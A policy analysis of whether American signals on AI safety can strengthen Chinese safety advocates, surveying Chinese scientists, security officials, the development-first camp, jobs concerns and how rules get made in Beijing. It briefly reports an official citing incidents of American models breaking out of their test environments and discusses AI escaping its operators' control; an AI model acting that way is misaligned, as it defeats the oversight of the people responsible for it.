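# Can American signals on AI safety strengthen safety advocates in China?

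## The claim and the background to it

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and each government treats the technology as central to a wider rivalry. Some scientists and officials in both countries fear that these systems could do large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone design a new pathogen or by acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop (known as loss of control). The claim is that when the United States shows that it takes AI risk seriously, people in China who want more caution gain influence at home, and Chinese policy and developers become more careful.

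If the claim is true, the United States has a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on a treaty. An American safety law, or an American company's decision to hold back a model, might strengthen safety advocates in China without any negotiation. The two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI after their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, but Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). If the claim is false, the United States would give something up without strengthening those advocates.

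### Five links and three answers

The claim packs together five smaller ones, and each can fail separately:

1. The United States sends a signal, meaning a statement or act from which others infer what its government or companies intend or believe.
2. People in China notice it.
3. They believe it.
4. It strengthens safety advocates in an argument inside China. Safety advocates are the Chinese scientists, advisers and officials who want large-scale AI risks to weigh more in policy.
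5. Government policy or company conduct changes as a result.

If an American company delayed a model because it misbehaved in testing, Chinese researchers would probably hear of it within a day. They would be slower to believe the stated reason, since a sceptic in Beijing could take the delay for marketing, or for cover while the company trains something better. Those who did believe it would then have to use it to win an argument with colleagues who would rather build faster, and that win would have to change the rules or a laboratory's practice. If each of these four steps had an 80 percent chance of happening, independently of the others, all four would happen only about 41 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure is invented, but it shows how a claim can sound plausible at every step and still be more likely wrong than right.

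An American signal can also appear to have influenced China when it did not, because a Chinese measure that follows an American one may have the same cause. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, traces the surge of Chinese safety talk in the first half of 2023 to the release of ChatGPT a few months before. ChatGPT was an American product, but its release was not meant as a warning about AI.

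The question has three competing answers. The first is that signals help. A commentary published by Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, leans this way. It argues that if Washington treats China purely as a strategic rival in AI, it risks narrowing the room for practical work on shared dangers. A different stance would presumably widen that room, though this argument is about cooperation between the two countries, not about whether safety advocates win arguments within China. The second answer is that signals make no difference, because Beijing follows its own interests. Sheehan comes close to this in his 2026 article, where he expects the most important decisions to happen inside each country, out of cold self-interest and regardless of what the other does. He doesn't fully hold this view, because he also thinks that leaders who know nothing of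 the other side's precautions will assume a reckless race. The third answer is that signals do harm, because American restraint gives an opening to the development-first camp, the Chinese officials, firms and commentators who believe that falling behind in AI is the greater danger. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the common fear behind this answer, that China would keep its speed while America slowed and would eventually take the lead. The article disputes this, on grounds that depend on how far behind China is.

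### Why "faction" misleads, and what influence means

China's AI safety advocates belong to overlapping circles of university scientists, researchers at state-backed laboratories, policy scholars on advisory bodies, and officials in ministries with different responsibilities, rather than to an organised faction opposed to a development faction. As Sheehan explained in 2024, academics tend to staff the government's advisory bodies and often have more influence on policy than their American peers, while Chinese business leaders are less willing or able than American ones to shape public debate. He also found several parts of the state competing to lead on AI governance, so a ministry that takes up the safety cause may be trying to expand its authority as well as to improve safety.

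Chinese experts who worry about AI safety also don't form a distinct faction. Two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety contributed to a government standard for generative AI that puts political content at the top of its list of dangers, according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language. People who share a worry also disagree about how urgent it is. At the main Chinese AI conference in July 2024, Gao Wen called human-level AI a distant possibility, although he had co-written a paper in 2021 on the catastrophic potential of self-improving AI. Other senior scientists wanted an urgent shift of research towards safety.

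If there is no faction whose seats one could count, influence needs some other measure. Four things are observable:

- appointments, such as who leads a new institute or sits on the body that drafts a law;
- budgets, above all the money for safety research and testing;
- binding rules, which a company breaks at a cost;
- company practice, for instance whether developers test for dangerous abilities before release and hold a model back when the results are bad.

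A phrase in an official speech or declaration is evidence that an idea has reached the speaker. In September 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control", and two years later nearly the same words appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping introduced. Sheehan treats this as a real step up, from one ministry's soft law to a principle endorsed by the leadership, but no developer had to do anything differently because of it. He also says that the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) that China signed in Britain in November 2023, placed no new requirements on anyone, and that Chinese officials had other reasons to sign, chiefly the fear of being excluded from international rule-making.

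Even a new institution can be a misleading sign. In 2024 Sheehan named the creation of a Chinese counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes as a strong sign to watch for. China has since created something like one, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself as that counterpart. A Carnegie Endowment assessment (2025) attributed the government's support for it mainly to a wish to take part in global affairs. A new institution is better evidence than a new phrase, but its budget and powers would be better evidence than its existence.

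### One word for safety and security

Another reason official Chinese texts are hard to use as evidence is that the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and only the context shows which is meant. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, a government-backed document from 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, uses "safety" in the title but "security" in the first principle, which calls for equal emphasis on development and security.

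One common use of *anquan* concerns political content. The standard that the China Media Project examined, which China's internet regulator released in March 2025, covers 31 "main safety and security risks". Violations of "core socialist values" come first, including undermining national unity and social stability. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it at least monthly. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated a draft national standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. In their introduction, its analysts likewise found that the draft's main purpose was to stop output that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography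 and copyright infringement to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

In another use, *anquan* covers much the same ground as "AI safety" does in English, including loss of control. Xi spoke in 2026 of the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in a passage that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for international limits on AI and chose its quotations to show Chinese willingness, so the memo is a poor guide to how typical they are.)

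The China Media Project objects that Western readers see the second meaning where Chinese officials intend the first. Its main example is a pledge signed in December 2024 by seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), saw a "surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries, because the signatories promised to test for severe threats and to be open about what their frontier models can do, in language close to that of an international pledge made in Seoul. The China Media Project replies that ten of the seventeen also contributed to the standard with the 31 risks, and that companies must file a model with the internet regulator and meet its standards before they can legally launch it in China. So the signatories probably understood "AI safety" as the Party does, with the security of the regime first. To check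 this, the China Media Project's researcher asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave a stock answer about the government's good work. The third, Alibaba's Qwen3, named some programmes but also praised official policy.

The objection is right about the standard, and the chatbot test shows that the content rules affect what chatbots say. The test is weaker evidence about the pledge, because a company can censor a chatbot to satisfy the regulator and also test whether the underlying model would help someone build a weapon. An evasive answer about Uyghur culture doesn't show whether the company has done that safety testing.

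Sheehan, whom the China Media Project criticises by name, tells the meanings apart by looking at the context in which the word appears. He applied this method to a document that the Party leadership issued in July 2024 after its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. One clause called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. It appeared in a subsection on public security that also covered disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety, while the document touched on content from generative AI elsewhere. Sheehan concluded that the clause referred to large-scale threats to the public, not censorship. He then checked the official commentaries, which were mixed. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations but none of the extreme risks, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called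 for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

Sheehan used the same method to reach the opposite reading of an older formula, that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". When Party leaders used it, he judged from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. The method seems the best available, but its results depend on how much context the reader considers. The plenum clause is in a section on national security, and the glossary entry Decoding China's *Security* describes the primary goal of China's "comprehensive national security" as protecting the Party's rule. A reader who considers only the section heading could agree with the China Media Project, but the neighbouring clauses on medicines and pathogens support Sheehan's reading.

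### Who decides, and how far behind China is

The Party leadership has final authority over AI. In 2025 the Politburo, its top body of about two dozen officials, held its first dedicated meeting on AI development and safety since 2018, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Ministries and regulators write the rules, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has taken the lead on generative AI. Scholars advise, and their publications help shape the domestic debate but are not official policy, as AI Safety in China cautioned when it collected expert views around the 2026 summit.

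These people make their decisions while China is behind the United States in AI. The best current estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by six to seven months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, rated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, as similar overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported an Epoch comparison of newer models that also found a lag of six to seven months. It added that the lag could grow to nine months as Washington closes loopholes in chip rental and American companies get better at blocking distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another.

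Analysts disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI saw it widening, with DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, while an independent index showed it roughly steady. Bloomberg Intelligence saw it shrinking to a record low. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the best American and best Chinese scores on the LiveBench benchmark differed by 3 per cent in October. That difference in scores on one test cannot be converted into months. On the broader Artificial Analysis index, the leading Chinese model in Tom's Hardware's report scored 47 points, against 65 for the leading American one.

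All the estimates in months compare models by public release date, which is a weakness because American companies often use their best models internally for months first. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead to account for this. It also asks how large the lead would be if Chinese developers could not follow so closely. It starts from work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that the top American laboratories have about sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, that on past trends this should give them a lead of about thirteen months, and that distillation removes about half of that lead. ChinaTalk admits that the evidence for the effect of distillation is thin.

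Seen from Washington, how much the US risks by sending a safety signal depends on its lead over China in AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has argued this about pacing, the deliberate slowing of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In his view, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", a remark that 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes as the logic against slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If no lead ever feels safe, the US is least likely to send the signals that require it to give up the most, and signals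 it doesn't send can't strengthen safety advocates in China.

In Beijing, China's lag behind the United States strengthens the case for speed. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that China's leaders worry about falling further behind at least as much as they worry about safety, and that their advisers like to repeat an old Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." To someone who thinks that way, an American slowdown is a chance to catch up. That chance may be smaller than it looks, because a slower America would leave China less to copy. If ChinaTalk's figures are roughly right, China would be thirteen or fourteen months behind without American work to follow.

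## Who in China argues for AI safety, and who puts development first

An American signal can strengthen safety advocates in China only if it concerns a danger the advocates worry about and Chinese officials listen to those advocates. People in the Chinese debate worry about different dangers, and the groups below overlap.

| Group | What they fear | What they want | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and policy scholars | AI that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon | Safety research, testing, international agreements | Advisory bodies, state-backed laboratories, personal standing |
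| Security officials | Propaganda, cyberattacks and spying by adversaries who use AI | Monitoring, security reviews, laws, Chinese-made chips | They run ministries and regulators |
| Development-first camp | Dependence on the United States, weak growth | Faster development and adoption, lighter rules | Economic planners, company founders who meet the leadership |
| Officials and advisers worried about jobs | Layoffs and the anger that could follow | Employment assessments, retraining, obstacles to dismissal | The labour ministry, planners, state media |

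### Scientists and policy scholars

Andrew Yao is the most eminent of the safety advocates and the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. He leads the College of AI at Tsinghua University, and Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Yao also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech in its account of how Yao and a few colleagues set up CnAISDA.

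Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the expert committee whose 2021 wording on human control later reappeared in Xi's initiative. In a May 2024 article in *Science*, he, Yao and others warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems."

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance and directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety. He signed two international statements in 2023, one calling for a pause in training the largest models and the other comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safe enough to rule out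 catastrophe.

Zhou Bowen is in a different position because he directs an organisation that builds AI, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. He previously worked for IBM and the online retailer JD.com. Around the end of 2024, he and his co-authors proposed the "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, forming a 45-degree line when plotted against each other. Zhou thinks safety work has fallen behind. His rule could justify slowing capabilities down until safety catches up, or spending more on safety while capabilities advance rapidly. His laboratory has done the second. It runs one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay based mostly on Chinese-language speeches and papers.

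Gao Wen is harder to place. His 2021 paper on catastrophic risk appears to be *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Huang Tiejun, who now chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, wrote with six others. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) The paper traces the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people may be unable to control. It recommends better understanding of AI systems, work on alignment and control, and common standards for building and training them. Its proposals are muddled in places. For example, it recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then says a paragraph later that this would be extremely difficult.

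Gao said in 2024 that human-level AI was distant. This doesn't contradict the paper, since a person can believe that AGI would be dangerous and also that it is decades away. But someone with both beliefs has little reason to ask for a slowdown now. Huang signed the 2023 call for a pause, but in forecasts made nearly ten years apart he has predicted that AGI will arrive around 2045. By 2025 he was arguing that the right response to a greater threat is a stronger defense.

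Yao, Xue and Zeng are leading figures in CnAISDA, which Singer and colleagues describe as holding a minority position in a policy debate still focused heavily on development and competitiveness. These advocates are well placed but few, and the same names recur in nearly every account of the Chinese safety debate.

### Security officials

Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, runs China's main civilian intelligence agency and can make himself heard without an advisory committee. On 13 September 2026, he published an article about AI in a magazine owned by the internet regulator. A Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI so far.

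Chen's first concern is that "hostile forces" will use generated text, images and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, cheaply and on a large scale. He calls this a direct threat to "China's political, institutional and ideological security", as translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His other concerns include AI that finds weaknesses in computer systems, foreign agencies that use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products. He also objects to countries restricting technology exports in the name of national security, and warns that algorithms increasingly determine how accurate and effective military strikes are. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, notes that the article doesn't mention human extinction.

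In nearly all of these examples, a person or a foreign state uses AI against China. Yao and Zeng worry instead about an AI system that acts against the people who built it. Some of Chen's remedies would still suit them. He wants stronger security reviews, faster progress on laws that cover research and development as well as use, and a supervision platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warning. A platform designed to catch hostile propaganda would not detect that a model can help design a pathogen, but adding a test for that to an existing platform is probably easier than persuading a government to build a new one.

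Chen does not oppose fast development, however. He asks for more research on chips and basic software, and in Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he treats innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement." News that American models had become better at hacking would support his case for more control, but it would equally support a case for Chinese models of the same strength. An American law on loss of control would help his case much less.

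### The case for development first

Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar of AI, took the title of one analysis from the Party phrase that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), she was writing about the period after regulators had softened China's rules for generative AI. The phrase rests on a serious argument that caution can itself harm security. A country that depends on a rival for an important technology can't make itself secure by regulating that technology well, because the rival can cut off the supply or use it as a weapon.

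China's economic problems strengthen the argument for putting development first. Growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and some local governments could not pay salaries. Anger about the economy contributed to the protests against Covid lockdowns late that year. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Party leaders have reason to see an industry that could raise productivity as a source of stability, and a rule that holds it back as a risk.

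When Washington restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022, many in China thought the measures might threaten the survival of the country's AI industry. Singer and Sheehan judge that the effect was modest at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. Later restrictions may have hurt more. But the export controls had already given the development-first camp evidence that the United States will use a technological lead against China when it has one. China's history of foreign domination gives this evidence emotional force. According to openDemocracy, when the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, his words recalled the Opium Wars.

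Business leaders also argue for putting development first. According to the investment site Insider Monkey, Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360 and a member of China's national political advisory body, has said that falling behind is the greatest security risk in AI. Since his company sells security products, one might have expected him to name a danger it could protect against. *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin 2026) reports that China's leading AI companies are set on overtaking the United States and that people there regard the fear of losing control as an American problem. These companies also have access to China's top leaders. Within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi.

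Two further beliefs make fast development look safe. One is that others will solve the safety problems first. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told Thompson in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work on alignment and security. If they are right, spending heavily on safety now would buy them something they could soon get almost free.

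The other belief is that the state can always step in. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. According to Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, a Russian summary of the report, one interviewee pointed out that the authorities can cut the power to an entire city, and asked how anyone could convince the Party that something living inside a computer was a threat.

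This confidence has some basis, since the Chinese state can shut down a domestic company faster than most governments could. But a shutdown works only if officials notice the problem in time and the system runs on machines they control. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and a blackout in China would not stop a copy running in Brazil. Borrowing safety work from American laboratories may also fail, because a method that makes one model safe may not work on another, and the laboratories may not have solved the problem by the time China needs the answer.

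The strength of the safety camp depends on how Chinese leaders see their own position. Singer and Sheehan find that since 2017 the leadership has loosened its rules when it felt behind in technology and tightened them when it felt strong. If China catches up, there might therefore be more room for caution. But past tightening mostly concerned information and the power of technology companies, so more of it would not necessarily help the people who worry about losing control of AI. The pattern has been harder to interpret since DeepSeek's success, because the leadership is now confident in Chinese AI but faces a weak economy.

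### Jobs

In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Matt Sheehan asked a group of about twelve Chinese AI policy specialists to rank a list of risks, including bias, catastrophic risk and the effect on employment, by how much each worried them over the coming decade. He reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that jobs rose from sixth out of seven in 2024 to second in 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else. Catastrophic risk must therefore have ranked well below jobs in 2026, even among people who inform regulation and company policy. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific. The group was small and selected, and participants may not have ranked the risks by their real beliefs.

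A dispute in Wuhan seems to have contributed to the change. In the summer of 2024, a taxi company there published a letter accusing technology firms of taking drivers' "rice bowls", or livelihoods. A Baidu robotaxi then hit a pedestrian, and the complaint spread widely online. Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that the episode had made officials take job losses seriously.

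Officials have begun to respond. The government's 2025 "AI+" plan, which promotes AI across the whole economy, calls for assessing the risk to employment. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised measures to deal with AI's effects, but two months later it had produced nothing concrete. An arbitrator in Beijing ruled that a company can't lawfully dismiss someone just because AI can now do the job.

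Surveys suggest that AI's effect on work gets attention in China because many people worry about it. In a Tencent Research Institute survey of more than 3,000 Chinese internet users, nearly 80 percent worried that AI would devalue their professional skills. Younger respondents reported more anxiety about their work, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*. In a 2025 *People's Daily* report, 71.59 percent of young respondents said they worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". That wording combines two worries, so someone anxious about finding a good job for reasons unrelated to AI would presumably have agreed.

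Job losses get officials' attention more easily than loss of control does, because the people affected can complain and officials can count them. The same regulators have to divide their time between job losses and frontier risk. Concern about jobs could also give safety advocates some allies, since an official who fears unrest has a reason to slow the spread of AI. But rules that make dismissals harder slow the use of AI in offices and factories without affecting how quickly laboratories train more capable models or how well they test them.

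### How many people fear extreme risk

MIRI's July 2026 collection gives the impression that concern about extreme risk is common in China. Seven of its twelve entries are statements by officials or documents that the Chinese government issued or signed. In MIRI's excerpts, only two of those seven mention AI in general escaping human control: Xi's speech of July 2026, and a 2023 statement in which China's ambassador to the United Nations compared AI to "a runaway wild horse". The others mostly call for global rules or warn against reckless competition, and in one Xi agrees with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The other five entries depend on CnAISDA and four individuals: Yao, Zeng, Xue, and Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua. Zeng speaks in three of the five.

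The officials were also speaking to foreign audiences, at the United Nations, at Davos, to an American president, or at a Shanghai conference with foreign guests. In these settings China has an interest in appearing responsible and in promoting rules made at the United Nations, where it has more weight than in forums that Western governments lead. MIRI's collection is good evidence that Chinese leaders are willing to talk about loss of control, but it can't show how much they worry about it.

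Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues that Chinese companies worry less than American ones about losing control of AI. American laboratories are concentrating on recursive self-improvement, or using AI systems to develop better ones, and some of their leaders believe the process could soon run beyond human control. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they believe takeoff is far away. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that policymakers seem to agree, and that they concentrate on supply chains and on spreading AI through the economy. Like Chen, they worry most about political and social risks, from deepfakes of leaders to chatbots that make people dependent on them. Chan asks why they would accept a slowdown if they don't think a crisis is near.

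Chan does see limited signs of change. The Chinese authorities have become more worried about cyberattacks. Besides Xi's remark on loss of control, Chan points to a senior official at the internet regulator who has warned of extreme loss of control and cited incidents in which American models broke out of their test environments.

Chan and MIRI can both be right. The officials whom MIRI quotes don't say when they expect AI to escape control, and a leader who thinks it could happen in twenty years can sincerely call for early warning systems while pressing companies to go faster. The important disagreement is therefore about timing. Chorzempa offers the best challenge to Chan on this point. He says he is an outlier in thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and he notes that both DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot describe AGI as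 their goal. Thompson adds that, in a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder appeared devoted to building AGI.

This evidence shows companies' ambition to build AGI more than their fear of it. A company that believes AGI is close may decide to hurry, particularly if it expects to borrow others' safety work. The evidence also covers only companies, not China's political leaders. Sheehan told Thompson that those leaders, unlike Americans, don't see each new development as a step toward AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that even Chinese scientists who expect AGI tend to imagine it arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Chan's account of the leadership seems more likely to be right than wrong, though he infers it largely from what policymakers focus on.

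Two surveys cited in *Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian, 2026) show public enthusiasm for AI in China. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. In a 2025 KPMG study, 73 percent of Chinese respondents were willing to trust what AI systems produce and to share information with them at work, compared with 52 percent of Americans. Qian doesn't give the sample size for either survey.

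The Bulgarian article *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?* summarises a CNN report with other figures, again without giving sample sizes. Ipsos found that 83 percent of Chinese respondents considered AI products or services exciting, compared with 33 percent of Americans. Edelman found that 86 percent of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39 percent in the United States. People who trust the state to handle whatever goes wrong have less reason to worry about AI. But Edelman asked people in a one-party state to judge their own government, and some will have given the answer they considered safe.

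None of these questions is about catastrophe. A person can find AI useful and exciting and still think it might one day escape control. Qian also questions the apparent enthusiasm, since people may be rushing to learn AI tools for fear of being left behind. Many Chinese families lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s and learned that the only acceptable response to upheaval was to adapt. For the claim about American signals, the surveys mainly suggest that safety advocates can't count on public alarm about extreme risk to support their argument.

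### Public statements, private belief and influence

Counting public statements about AI risk in China could understate private concern as easily as overstate it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that experienced people avoid contradicting Party policy, and that a prominent expert may repeat a message on instruction without believing it. Experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view, so a scientist who talks about loss of control may mean it. But a scientist who privately wants a slowdown may keep quiet because the leadership wants growth.

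Some people who speak about AI safety also have other reasons to do so. The essay's author suspects that certain experts comment on it to join an international class of far-sighted scientists. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, so he gains if others share his concern. However, his warnings began before ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that he is following a fashion.

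There is less reason to suspect that such statements are a show for foreigners, since most of those the essay collects come from Chinese-language speeches to Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad. They reach Chinese people who follow AI, and may affect how those people respond to the next accident or law.

Influence is even harder to establish. Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group may be affecting the leadership's thinking, because the Politburo's study session in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring and emergency response systems. The scientists may have supplied that language, but security officials could equally have asked for it, since Chen proposed much the same remedies a year and a half later.

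How a person's institution spends its money is better evidence of their beliefs than their public statements. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, but the academy he chairs has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen took up AI safety later and has described the danger less dramatically, but his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

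## How an argument about AI risk becomes policy in Beijing

Chinese scientists who want tighter control over advanced AI depend on officials to write the rules. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes how ideas like theirs reach those officials. He broke finished regulations into their terms and requirements and traced each one back to the academics, journalists and officials behind it. From this he developed a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world events that create a problem, the worldview of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" where scholars and companies argue over solutions, and the Party and state bodies that write the rules.

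Ideas often move back and forth between these layers, and Sheehan found that most of the activity on AI was in the last two. A safety advocate would normally start in the debate among experts and hope to finish with an enforced technical standard, but an idea can fail at any point in between.

### Public and expert debate

China's first binding rules on algorithms began as an effort to control information. In 2017 the Party turned against ByteDance, whose apps let algorithms choose what news people read, because it saw a threat to its own power to set the agenda. While officials worked on a response, journalists and academics documented how delivery companies' algorithms pushed couriers into dangerous work, and there was a public outcry. Because of this pressure from outside government, the regulation on recommendation algorithms, issued at the end of 2021, also protects workers whose schedules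 an algorithm sets.

Companies take part too. Tencent got the word "deepfakes" replaced with the blander "deep synthesis", which regulators then used in the title of their 2022 regulation.

According to Sheehan, few participants in this debate argue against the Party's ideology, and a proposal that contradicts Xi's expressed wishes is not considered. Within those limits, in 2023 he found the discussion of AI unusually lively, perhaps because the questions were technical and new, and because ministries and state-owned companies had not spent decades defending their interests in the field. AI has since become far more important to the economy and to the rivalry with Washington, so the debate may be more constrained now.

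Foreign ideas enter most easily at this stage. Chinese policy analysts had hoped to get practical help with writing rules from the European Union's AI Act, but the Europeans moved slowly and China had to go first. Sheehan found that becoming a model for other countries was a small bonus for China and did little to drive its regulations.

### Advisory committees and think tanks

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, has technical experts who work closely with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance has written reports on what China could learn from algorithm rules abroad. The regulator relies on outside experts like these when it drafts rules, so an idea that none of them takes up probably won't be included, even though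 they have no formal veto.

Foreigners sometimes work with these advisers directly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, describes a report on frontier risk that Zeng Yi co-led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. About 40 experts from Chinese and international institutions contributed. They wrote it for the World Internet Conference, so a Cambridge scholar's concerns about human survival reached a forum organised by the CAC, China's main AI regulator. The report also proposed a system centred on the United Nations, Beijing's preferred venue, which must have made it easier for officials to accept.

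### Ministries competing for the file

The CAC became the leading ministry by controlling several stages of the process. It brought its favoured issues to the Party's Central Committee. Once the committee approved them, the CAC wrote the drafts, often with experts from other ministries' think tanks. It then asked those ministries to sign the final version, which gave them a stake in enforcing it.

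The CAC specializes in online content, and Sheehan doubted in 2023 that it could keep the lead once regulation moved into areas such as frontier research. It has kept the lead so far, at least in safety guidance, so the main agency on loss of control is one that built its expertise on censorship. Other ministries have their own claims. The science ministry oversees research, the industry ministry oversees companies, and the Minister of State Security has asked for a risk control system of his own design. An advocate who fails with one ministry can try another, although each is likely to define the danger to suit its powers.

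The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has the clearest means of obstructing safety rules. Singer and Sheehan describe how it has pushed for evaluations of how new regulations would affect the economy, especially business confidence. A rule that would delay a model by six months would do badly in such an evaluation.

Foreign governments usually raise AI risk through China's foreign ministry. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, Washington sent some of its best technical people to talk about AI safety, while the Chinese delegation consisted more of foreign affairs officials with other priorities. The talks stalled. None of the ten governance documents that Sheehan listed in 2023 came from the foreign ministry, so a warning delivered through diplomats still has to reach the officials who write the rules.

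### The Party leadership

Xi can settle any question he chooses to. He personally decided to cancel the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, and gave feedback on plans to crack down on private tutoring. Sheehan saw no sign of such direct involvement in AI regulation. State media didn't credit Xi with directing the rules, and the rules lacked the hard line he usually takes on complicated trade-offs when he intervenes. Many provisions came from think tanks and academics. Xi set the direction and provided the final check, since no ministry would contradict something he had said.

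Xi may be more involved now. In July 2026 he attended China's biggest AI conference for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. His involvement could help safety advocates, because a single sentence from him can make every ministry pay attention. But if he decided that caution was an American trick, the open debate the advocates depend on could end quickly.

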